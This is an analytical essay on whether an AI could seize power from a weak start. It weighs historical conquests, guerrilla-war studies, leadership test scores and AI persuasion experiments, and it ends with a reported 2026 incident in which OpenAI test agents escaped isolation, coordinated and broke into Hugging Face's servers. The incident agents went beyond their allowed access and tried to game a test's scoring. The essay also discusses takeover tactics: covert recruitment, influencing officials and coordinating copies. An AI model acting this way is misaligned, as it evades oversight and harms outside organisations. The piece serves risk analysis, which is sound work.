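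Atahualpa's capture also kept his army from attacking later. Inca commanders took orders from him, and he told them to leave the Spaniards alone while he collected a huge ransom in gold and silver. This gave Pizarro months to receive reinforcements and learn about the country's divisions. He had Atahualpa killed in July 1533, then marched on Cuzco, the capital, with the help of Inca nobles and other peoples who had opposed Atahualpa.

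In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond lists four battles on the road to Cuzco in which between 30 and 110 Spanish horsemen defeated thousands of Inca soldiers. Surprise cannot fully explain these victories, because by then the Incas knew what horses were. They still had no good way to stop a charge on open ground.

Within four years of the Spanish invasion, the Incas had found a way to fight horsemen. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, escaped and rebelled in 1536. His forces waited until columns of Spanish reinforcements entered mountain gorges, where horses were of little use, then rolled boulders down on them. Kokotajlo counts four columns wiped out. But Manco could not retake Cuzco, where fewer than 200 Spaniards held out with many native allies, and an Inca attack on Lima failed on the flat coastal plain, where horsemen could charge. The Incas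 learned quickly, but by then the Spaniards had towns, allies and a port through which more soldiers could arrive.

### Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés's side grew much larger during the conquest of the Aztec empire. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on the way and allied with others, most importantly the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the capital. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him for several months.

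Taking the ruler hostage worked less well in Mexico than in Peru. In the summer of 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards, Moctezuma died, and Cortés escaped at night with heavy losses. Spanish writers attributed Moctezuma's death to stones thrown by his own subjects, while Aztec accounts blamed the Spaniards. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that Spanish sources recast the conquest as a just war, which is a reason to doubt their version of events such as his death.

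Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala and came back in 1521. By Kokotajlo's figures, he then had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Spaniards made up at most slightly over 1% of the attacking army, and the final siege was fought between two large armies of roughly similar size.

The attackers also had 13 sailing boats, which they used to control the lake around the city. A Spanish shipwright designed them, Tlaxcalans helped build them, and thousands of porters carried the parts over the mountains. Cortés acquired this fleet during the war by combining Spanish knowledge with other people's labour. Opponents of the armed-child argument expect an AI to do the same sort of thing.

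Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition, which the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. Readers of Kokotajlo's post objected that the Spanish won mostly because of disease, not strategy. He replied that Cortés had ruled through Moctezuma for months by then, and that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies. That is a good answer for the early part of the conquest but a weaker one for the siege, since the epidemic had killed Moctezuma's successor and many experienced soldiers a few months before it began. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the ruler whose death started the civil war, so disease helped Pizarro before he arrived.

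### The conquests as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo was arguing against people who thought that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined before it could take over. He concludes that a small force has sometimes conquered large regions despite having a tiny share of the world's resources, only moderately better technology and cunning, little knowledge of the place, and quarrels among its own members. One of his examples is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1507, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Disease did not help Albuquerque, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

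Kokotajlo argues that weapons were not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards owed to experience. They had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

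The historian Matthew Restall agrees about the conquistadors' experience but rates their ability less highly. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that seizing a ruler and recruiting his enemies were routine Spanish methods rather than strokes of genius. He gives much of the credit for the conquest to native allies, along with disease and steel. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for destroying Tenochtitlan, and they may have seen Cortés as a useful recruit to a war they were already fighting. They were wrong about how it would end, but this took decades to become clear, as settlers kept arriving and the native population collapsed.

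Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757 with about 3,000 men against around 50,000. These numbers are especially misleading because Clive had conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, and most of the Bengali army stood aside during the battle.

These cases support Kokotajlo's picture of humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers more than they support a picture of humans fighting robots. "A tiny share of resources" is also a slightly odd description of what the conquerors had, since they won after gaining control of other people's resources. Kokotajlo can accept this, because his point is about what a side needs at the start.

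Another objection is that the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. According to a reply to a reader at Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, the Europeans' great advantage besides disease was that they brought modern weapons. Without any modern tools, they would have needed decades to build guns from scratch. A shipwreck in 1511 supports this. It left fewer than twenty Spaniards on the coast of Yucatán with almost nothing. They knew as much about guns and steel as the soldiers Cortés later brought, but the Maya killed or enslaved them, and only two were still alive when he arrived.

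An AI that escaped onto a stranger's computer would in some ways resemble the shipwrecked sailors, because it would know about weapons but have none. Unlike them, it would have factories already in existence around it. Lee doubts that this would be enough. He imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers, and asks how it would build an army. Large factories need permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and the workers would notice what they were making. This is a strong argument against an AI secretly building its own army, but it applies less to an AI that joins one side of an existing quarrel, as Cortés did, and can use that side's weapons.

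Kokotajlo also considers whether he has picked only the successes. The conquistadors had quite a few failures, though he says they did not have many. Maya fighters drove off the first Spanish expedition to Yucatán in 1517, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Juan Ponce de León died of a wound he received while trying to settle Florida in 1521. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland there in 1528, and four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for centuries. Even Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea route as it had planned.

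Several of these failures happened in places with no emperor or single capital to capture. Humanity today has no single ruler either, though many countries depend on the same few networks and suppliers.

Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, later read several histories of the conquests and reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

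Kokotajlo's central claim holds despite the objections, because an attacker does not need to start with more power than everyone else combined. His argument is weakest where it moves from the conquistadors to AI. The conquistadors' advantage came from practice, and no AI will have practised taking over the world. He suggests that superior intelligence might substitute for practice, but the conquests provide no evidence either way, because neither side was more intelligent.

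### Why strong states give up

France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of about 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 soldiers there and was losing. In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack used this reversal and others like it to argue that the side with more at stake can outlast a much stronger one.

Insurgents in a colony cannot invade the ruling country, so its survival is never in doubt. The war is total for the insurgents but limited for the stronger state, whose voters and politicians weigh it against everything else they want. If victory does not come quickly, they start to quarrel over the lives and money being spent. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's summary, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." At the peak of the war in Vietnam, less than a quarter of 1% of Americans were serving there. The United States had more soldiers, but no president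 could have sent them all. In Algeria, the French army destroyed the rebels' network in the capital in 1957, partly by using torture. News of the torture increased opposition to the war in France, and the French left within five years.

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) thought that this left too much unexplained, because strong states sometimes care intensely about small wars and some of those wars end in weeks. He proposed that the result depends on the combination of strategies the two sides use. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, and an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war. The stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, chiefly violence against civilians, including bombing meant to break their morale. If both sides use the same approach, the weaker side has no protection from the other's greater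 strength. If their approaches differ, the war drags on, which favours the weaker side.

He tested this on wars since 1800 in the Correlates of War data, a standard dataset. He measured each state's material power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because such states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. "Strong" therefore means at least a tenfold advantage before halving, which a state can reach with just over three times as many people and soldiers. For Vietnam, the ratio is (194 million × 2.5 million) / (19 million × 256,000), or about 100, which halving reduces to 50.

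Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005), the book that followed the article, puts the strong side's overall success rate at 71.5%. The rate fell steadily:

| Period | Wars | Strong side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The last column comes from the article, which covers slightly fewer wars in the later periods. The strong side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63% of the time when they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years instead of 2.7.

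A tenfold advantage thus gave the strong side roughly even odds after 1950, but a "loss" in these figures is often milder than a defeat. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates, including the one in Korea, and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. The finding about opposite approaches also rests on only 22 wars, of which the strong side failed to win 14. The 22 exclude some of the best-known guerrilla victories, in French Indochina, Algeria and Soviet Afghanistan, because he lists those three as wars in which both sides used the same approach.

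Strategy also cannot explain most of the trend. Between the first period and the last, the share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose by 16 percentage points. Strong sides win about 40 points less often in such wars, so the change should have lowered their success rate by 6 or 7 points, but it fell by 39. Adrien Schu similarly points out in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a critical summary of the book, that even in wars where both sides used the same approach, the weak side's share of victories rose from 7% in 1800–49 to 32% after 1950. Something else must have changed, and the spread of nationalism and cheap modern weapons are plausible causes.

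### Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four overlapping contests:

| Contest | American approach | Opponents' approach | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas | Direct | Indirect | Guerrillas |
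| Forced resettlement and the killing of guerrilla leaders | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

Each result fits his theory. North Vietnam also shows how a poorer side can learn. After its regular units lost to American firepower, it shifted more effort to guerrilla war, and its soldiers tried to get so close to the Americans that aircraft and artillery could not fire safely.

But Arreguín-Toft also says that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969, four years before they left. Schu points out that this concession undermines the theory, because it makes each side's willingness to continue the decisive factor, as Mack had argued. The Tet offensive of 1968 fits Mack's account too. The attackers suffered terrible losses, but the scale of the attack shocked Americans who had heard that victory was near, and Washington refused its generals' request for another 200,000 men.

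This way of winning would be hard for a hostile AI to copy in an open war. Humanity could not go home as the French and the Americans could. If people believed their survival was at stake, the war would be total for them as well, and they would have much less reason to tire of it. A guerrilla force also needs somewhere to hide and people willing to help it. For an AI, that would mean computers its enemies could not find or reach, and owners who kept them running.

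Mack's argument is more worrying if people do not think their survival is at stake. Shutting down a widely used AI system would be expensive, and governments would have to weigh that expense against other aims, as they did in colonial wars. An AI that kept each conflict small might face only the small share of humanity's resources that governments were willing to commit.

### How armies use what they have

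The political scientist Stephen Biddle asks why armies with similar numbers and weapons get such different results. In *Military Power* (2004), he reports that population or army size predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. This fits with Arreguín-Toft's 71.5%, because Biddle's wars include many in which the gap between the two sides was small.

Biddle's answer is force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. Since about 1918, firepower has been so deadly that soldiers survive by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups and having artillery fire force the enemy to take cover. Defenders do best if they arrange their positions many miles deep and keep reserves behind them. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks after a huge air bombardment. The Germans had far fewer tanks but a deep defence.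 The British advanced only a few miles and lost several hundred tanks.

Better technology does most harm to an army that neglects these methods. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), an article on the 1991 Gulf War, Biddle notes that fewer than one in 3,000 soldiers on the American-led side died. Some Iraqi units stood and fought, but they posted too few lookouts and hid their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which revealed the tanks' positions and did not stop shells. Biddle thinks advanced American weapons would have achieved much less against a skilled enemy. In Lanchester's terms, a and b each depend on the enemy's mistakes as well as on the weapon or soldier.

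The skill that Biddle describes belongs to thousands of people who have trained together. A brilliant planner cannot give it to troops who lack it, and even good troops face what Clausewitz called friction, the breakdowns and errors that make results differ from the plan. An AI that controlled drones directly would still need the drones, though it would have less need to train people.

### A better general

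Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an army would probably not win easily even if artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI at least as capable as people across most tasks, made its decisions. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for the university's Perry World House, he expects the first country to use AGI in war to gain real advantages, but smaller ones than many people fear. He is writing about a state that uses AGI against other states, not about an AI acting for itself.

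His first reason is that competent enemies make themselves unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and has a 20% chance of breaking through where the defender is strong and a 90% chance elsewhere. If the defender picks a side to defend at random, even a perfectly intelligent attacker succeeds only 55% of the time. But if the defender defends the north four times out of five and the attacker detects this, an attack in the south succeeds 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20%, or 76% of the time. Greater intelligence helps only as far as the enemy has habits to exploit. Leela's games at odds suggest that people have many such habits. Atahualpa did not choose his response at random either, because he did not think he was in a conflict.

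Weisiger's main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had realized this sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI could have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Pizarro's ambush was also a gamble, and the men who died in Florida show that such gambles could fail. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could count on victory, but not a reason to think it would never try.

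He also writes that "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense". Biddle's evidence supports this on a battlefield between modern armies, where even the best way of breaking through brings heavy losses. The claim is less convincing as a general rule, since clever attackers look for a way to avoid the defence. North Vietnam won without having to beat American divisions, which it could not do. Clive faced an army of 50,000 and made a deal with one of its commanders.

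Weisiger thinks AGI could most plausibly outperform people on computer networks. His argument about that case relies partly on air gaps, which physically separate critical machines from the internet, and he says that an AI has no reliable way across them. Crossing them is still possible, since the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, reached machines without an internet connection, probably on USB sticks that people carried in.

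Weisiger also considers speed. An AGI might direct swarms of drones faster than any human staff, but opponents develop countermeasures to new weapons. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting. Drones are also lost quickly, so the rate at which factories replace them limits what fast decisions can achieve. The Incas' boulders support his point about countermeasures, but they also show that countermeasures take time to find and help less if the enemy has already taken the capital. Weisiger adds that nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on the states that have them.

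Finally, Weisiger doubts that winning battles would bring political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He argues that no message, however well an AI wrote it, would persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and that suspicion of AI propaganda might harden their resistance. Mack's cases support him on occupation. But Cortés and Clive did not need to persuade their allies to act against their own interests, because the Tlaxcalans wanted Tenochtitlan destroyed and Mir Jafar wanted to rule Bengal.

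## Rulers, scientists and persuasion: power that depends on other people

Cortés and Clive won because other people fought for them or stood aside. Peacetime rulers depend on others even more, since a president who gives an order does almost none of the work of carrying it out. Patel (2026) bases an argument about AI on this dependence in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from out-scheming rivals. Games such as Go and Diplomacy make out-scheming rivals seem more important than it is because their designers made them reward strategic reasoning.

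His example is Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Trump's power fell when he left the presidency in January 2021 and rose when he returned to it in January 2025, though his intelligence can't have changed much on either day.

Still, he had to win elections to get that authority. Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, when the job looked like office work. He used it to appoint his supporters, and by 1929 he had driven Leon Trotsky, a much better speaker and writer, out of the party and then the country. Stalin's choice of allies showed skill at achieving his goals, though no exam would have measured it. People can therefore use skill to acquire authority, just as they can use it to acquire the guns in Yudkowsky's essay. Patel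 is right that skill with abstract concepts is a poor guide to power, but his point applies less to intelligence in the wider sense.

### Test scores of chief executives and politicians

Patel guesses that extreme power may be even less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height. Swedish records allow a partial check, because the army used to test nearly every man at about 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the results of 1.3 million men to the jobs they held between 2004 and 2010. About 26,000 ran companies, including 148 who ran large ones with assets over 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion). The army had recorded each man's height, his score on a test of reasoning, verbal and technical ability, and a psychologist's rating of traits such as persistence and emotional stability.

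The median head of a large company scored higher on an intelligence test than 83% of men, was rated higher by a psychologist than 92%, and was taller than 74%. When Adams and colleagues combined all three measures, about 5% of men still ranked above him. Some 18,000 of those men worked in management, but very few of them ran a large company.

Patel's guess about height is wrong for these men. On average, 1.1% of men were running a company of some size in a given year. Each extra standard deviation of test score went with a 0.55 percentage point increase in the chance of running one, and each extra standard deviation of height went with a 0.24 point increase. One extra centimetre of height went with about the same increase as 0.9 extra IQ points.

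Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, used the same army tests to study Swedish politicians. Members of parliament scored on average 0.84 standard deviations above the population, which on a bell curve is higher than about 80% of men. Mayors scored 0.68 above, or higher than about 75%. The averages in 2011, on a scale from 1 to 9, were:

| Group | Test score | Leadership rating |
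|---|---|---|
| Council candidates who lost | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The leadership rating came from a psychologist's interview, which the army gave only to men who scored at least 5 on the test.

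As Patel would expect, doctors and economists scored higher than the politicians who governed them. But scores also rose at each step from losing candidate to member of parliament. Elected politicians outscored the population, and family background does not explain most of that gap, because the gap between politicians and their brothers was 70% as large.

These figures cover only men in one peaceful democracy, none of whom had power like Stalin's. The figures reflect what people want as well as what they can get. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect many of the cleverest people find a chief executive's job too stressful and uncertain to be worth the pay.

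### What a weak correlation can hide

Test scores look more important at the lower end of the scale. About 35% of Swedish men scored below the middle band, but only one of the 148 heads of large companies did. The top band contained 4% of men and 25 of the 148 heads. A man in the top band was about 200 times as likely to run a large company as a man below the middle band, though that ratio depends heavily on the one head who scored that low. Yet only about one in 2,000 men in the top band ran a large company. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits they measured appear necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient. A reader on Dwarkesh's website makes the same point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

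A correlation also depends on how much people differ. Suppose that

power = b × intelligence + everything else

where "everything else" includes luck, charm, ambition and family. Measure intelligence in human standard deviations, set b to 1, and let everything else have a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between intelligence and power is then 1/√(1² + 3²), or about 0.32. Being one standard deviation cleverer adds 1 to a person's power, which ordinary bad luck can easily cancel. A mind 20 standard deviations above the average would gain 20, which bad luck would almost never cancel. Both facts are consistent with the same weak correlation among humans, so that correlation is poor evidence that a far greater intelligence would gain little power.

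It is equally poor evidence that such a mind would gain a lot, because b might be smaller outside the measured range. Tall men are more likely to become chief executives in Sweden, but that doesn't imply that a man four metres tall would run every company. The benefit may even level off among humans. PsyPost's *More intelligent individuals earn more money overall* describes a study of 59,387 Swedish men in which higher earners generally had higher test scores, except among those with very high or very low pay. Adams and colleagues, by contrast, found that chief executives' pay kept rising with their scores. It is also unclear what "20 standard deviations" would mean for a mind unlike any human's.

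Patel says that intelligence matters more between societies than between individuals. He takes this from the economist Garett Jones, who finds that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers, since people in smarter societies cooperate more, save more, and can organise work as complicated as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

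Spillovers are plausible, but averaging alone would also make the correlation stronger. Suppose the average intelligence of groups of 100 people from the example above varies with a standard deviation of 0.3. Most individual luck cancels out within a group, which reduces its standard deviation from 3 to 3/√100, also 0.3. The correlation between groups is then 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.71, even though nobody has benefited from anyone else's intelligence. Wealth also improves test scores by paying for schools, food and medicine. We therefore can't tell from the national figures how large the spillovers are. Patel's practical point doesn't depend on those figures, because making advanced chips clearly takes thousands of people.

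### Accomplices who lie and disobey

In his 2023 New Atlantis essay *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus says he thinks an AI that needed people's help would find it much harder to get them to do what it wanted than stories about hostile AI assume. He begins with a scenario from the science writer Stuart Ritchie, in which an AI without a body recruits accomplices by persuasion, bribery and blackmail, then threatens to have rogue officers destroy cities with nuclear weapons. Elkus objects that only the humans in such stories suffer from friction. The AI depends on other people for every physical act, but its accomplices never misunderstand it, cheat it or lose their nerve.

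Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it in secret, without most of his policy and military advisers. He needed agents in Ukraine to supply information, find collaborators and stir up unrest against the government. By Elkus's account, informants misled spies, spies misled senior officers, and the officers told Putin what he wanted to hear. Putin badly misjudged whether the Ukrainians would fight.

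This can happen even when subordinates are moderately honest. If bad news must pass from informant to spy to officer to ruler, and each of the three reports it 80% of the time, the ruler hears it only about half the time (0.8³). An AI that read every informant's report itself would avoid two of those steps, but it could still believe an informant who had lied. If it was hiding, it would also share Putin's difficulty with secrecy, because anyone it asked to check a report might learn of the plan. Putin could survive his mistake because he still had an army and a state, but an AI with few resources might not survive a similar one.

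Elkus adds that people already cheat the machines that manage them. Drivers for the taxi services Uber and Lyft have coordinated to make the companies' software raise fares, and fraudsters sell advertisers clicks from users who do not exist. Much of the online data an AI might use to learn about people would be fake. The people in these examples made money by cheating these systems but did not gain control of them. Uber's drivers, for example, still worked for the company, and its software still set their fares.

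Elkus admits that his objections do not "decisively refute" the scenarios. He complains that human greed and folly help the machine in them but never hinder it. That is a fair criticism of scenarios in which nothing goes wrong, but people can succeed despite friction. Clive won even though he depended on a conspirator who was betraying his own ruler and might have betrayed Clive too. How much friction would slow an AI depends partly on how persuasive it is, which researchers can measure.

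### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then typed back and forth, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

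The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group. Every group of humans achieved less:

| Human persuaders | Number | Gain over control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

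The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their conversations had changed someone's mind and what the AI would have written instead, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human belonged to.

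The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasiveness was closely related to the number of claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

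So these systems won by supplying more arguments than a champion debater could, not by finding better ones. That is still an advantage in a conflict, as it was for the chess bots that beat hurried grandmasters, but people could reduce it by slowing the conversation down. The advantage may also be slightly smaller than it was in the experiment, because nobody could paste in text and the humans had to type every message during the chat.

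The fourth experiment tested whether people would give up money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect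 on what they gave.

### From one conversation to months of obedience

The experiments do not test Weisiger's claim that no message would persuade people to act against their core interests. The participants had volunteered for a paid survey, nobody joined the chat to argue the other side, and changing their minds cost them at most £1. To command people, a hostile AI would have to get them to do risky or illegal things week after week, keep quiet about them, and carry on after friends or the police had told them to stop.

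The follow-up suggests that one good conversation would not keep accomplices loyal. An AI could keep talking to them, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. The AI could also pay them. Both methods leave time for an accomplice to have doubts or ask for more money.

An AI that sought accomplices in large numbers would also risk exposure. If it approached a million strangers, and one in 1,000 agreed to help while one in 100 reported it, it would have 1,000 helpers and the authorities would have 10,000 reports. Doubling its success rate would give it 2,000 helpers but hardly reduce the reports. Mass persuasion therefore suits an AI that can work openly, such as for a company or a political campaign, better than one in hiding.

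A hidden AI might do better to win over a few people who already have authority. A minister who trusted its advice could give orders that thousands of people would obey, much as Cortés ruled through Moctezuma. The experiments offer only indirect evidence about this, because they tested members of the public rather than officials with expert staff. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Officials also hear from rivals who want them to reject a proposal. But a minister may consult the same system every day for years and come to rely on it, and a 14-minute chat cannot reproduce that.

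### Copies that do not need to win people's trust

Patel concludes that people should expect automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. In an earlier essay, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argued that the main advantages of AI workers have "nothing to do with raw IQ" and come from being digital, because a firm can copy, merge and scale digital workers and managers.

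An AI running a firm that sells better products at lower prices could gain money and factories without a fight, which weakens the argument that humanity's greater resources would protect it. Customers would have to like the firm's products, but they would not have to accept an AI as their ruler. The state would still have some control, because the firm would need courts to enforce its contracts, and the government could tax it or close it.

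A reader on Dwarkesh Patel's website agrees that we should think about groups of AIs, but doesn't think this should reassure anyone. AIs can communicate with each other more easily than with people, and one AI can become a group by copying itself and sharing its memories. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of Patel's essay imagines thousands of nearly identical copies, each with a great physicist's understanding and Trump's feel for people. They could pursue a shared goal in ways humans might be unable to prevent or even notice.

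This is a good reply to part of Elkus's argument. A human conspirator may sell the plan or panic, but a copy with the same aims has much less reason to. The copies would sometimes disagree, since they would see different information and might receive different instructions. They would also tend to share weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one might fool them all, just as Pelrine's method repeatedly beat the same Go program.

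Copies also can't give one another what other people control, such as the land and permits a factory needs. By cooperating, copies can replace employees and fellow conspirators sooner than they can replace owners and officials.

How long people keep that power depends on how much work they hand over to AI. Stalin needed clerks, police and soldiers to carry out his orders, and in principle any of them could have refused. If a government or company gives those jobs to copies of one AI, fewer people can refuse, and whoever directs the copies needs less trust from others.

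## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. An agent is a running copy of an AI model with a task and software tools for doing it. These agents had no computers, money or legal authority of their own. Hugging Face owned its servers, and OpenAI owned the machines the agents ran on.

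OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do, published separate detailed accounts on 26 August. OpenAI wrote a technical report, while METR carried out its own inquiry with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days in OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 records of agents' work and a copy of the agents' messages. The three investigators could not read all of this material, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential details before publication, though METR stands by its conclusions.

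### A test that some agents could not pass

To measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep each agent away from the internet and from the other agents. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to see the models' full ability. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

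Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass, and found that they could leave messages on a service they all used. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some also found a way onto the internet.

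Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read the research paper about the test and expected the scoring program to check how each agent had got its flag, so they wanted to learn how the program worked and thought Hugging Face might have that information. METR concludes that this was a stronger motive than stealing solutions. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted the solutions, as described in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026). METR's explanation better fits the fact that most of the agents already had their flags.

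OpenAI's version of the test did not make the check, so an agent could have handed in its flag on the first evening and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days attacking another company, which OpenAI found did not improve their scores. Elkus complained that in stories about hostile AI, only the humans suffer from friction. These agents acted on a false belief about the test for most of a week, much as Putin acted on a false belief about Ukraine. Any of the agents could have tested that belief by risking one task.

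### What the agents gained

The agents began with 14 sets of login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed on the internet, which one agent found on 10 July and shared. On 11 July, a Saturday, agents got into Hugging Face's own servers. In under 13 hours they went from running programs on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run programs on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of computer code and obtained passwords for other company systems, including staff messaging. The Decoder reports a total of about 17,600 separate actions in two and a half days.

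The agents did little damage given how much access they had. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to security tests like the one they were taking. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models and datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

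This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a skilled side can acquire what it lacks. On 8 July the agents had no access to Hugging Face's servers, and four days later they had administrator-level access to some of them. But skill was not the only factor, because OpenAI was paying for a great deal of computing. OpenAI's analysis found that the agents behind the incident had used unusually large amounts of reasoning, and a single agent with little computing might have failed. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) adds that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy but used familiar techniques. A competent human team might have done the same things more slowly.

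### How well the copies worked together

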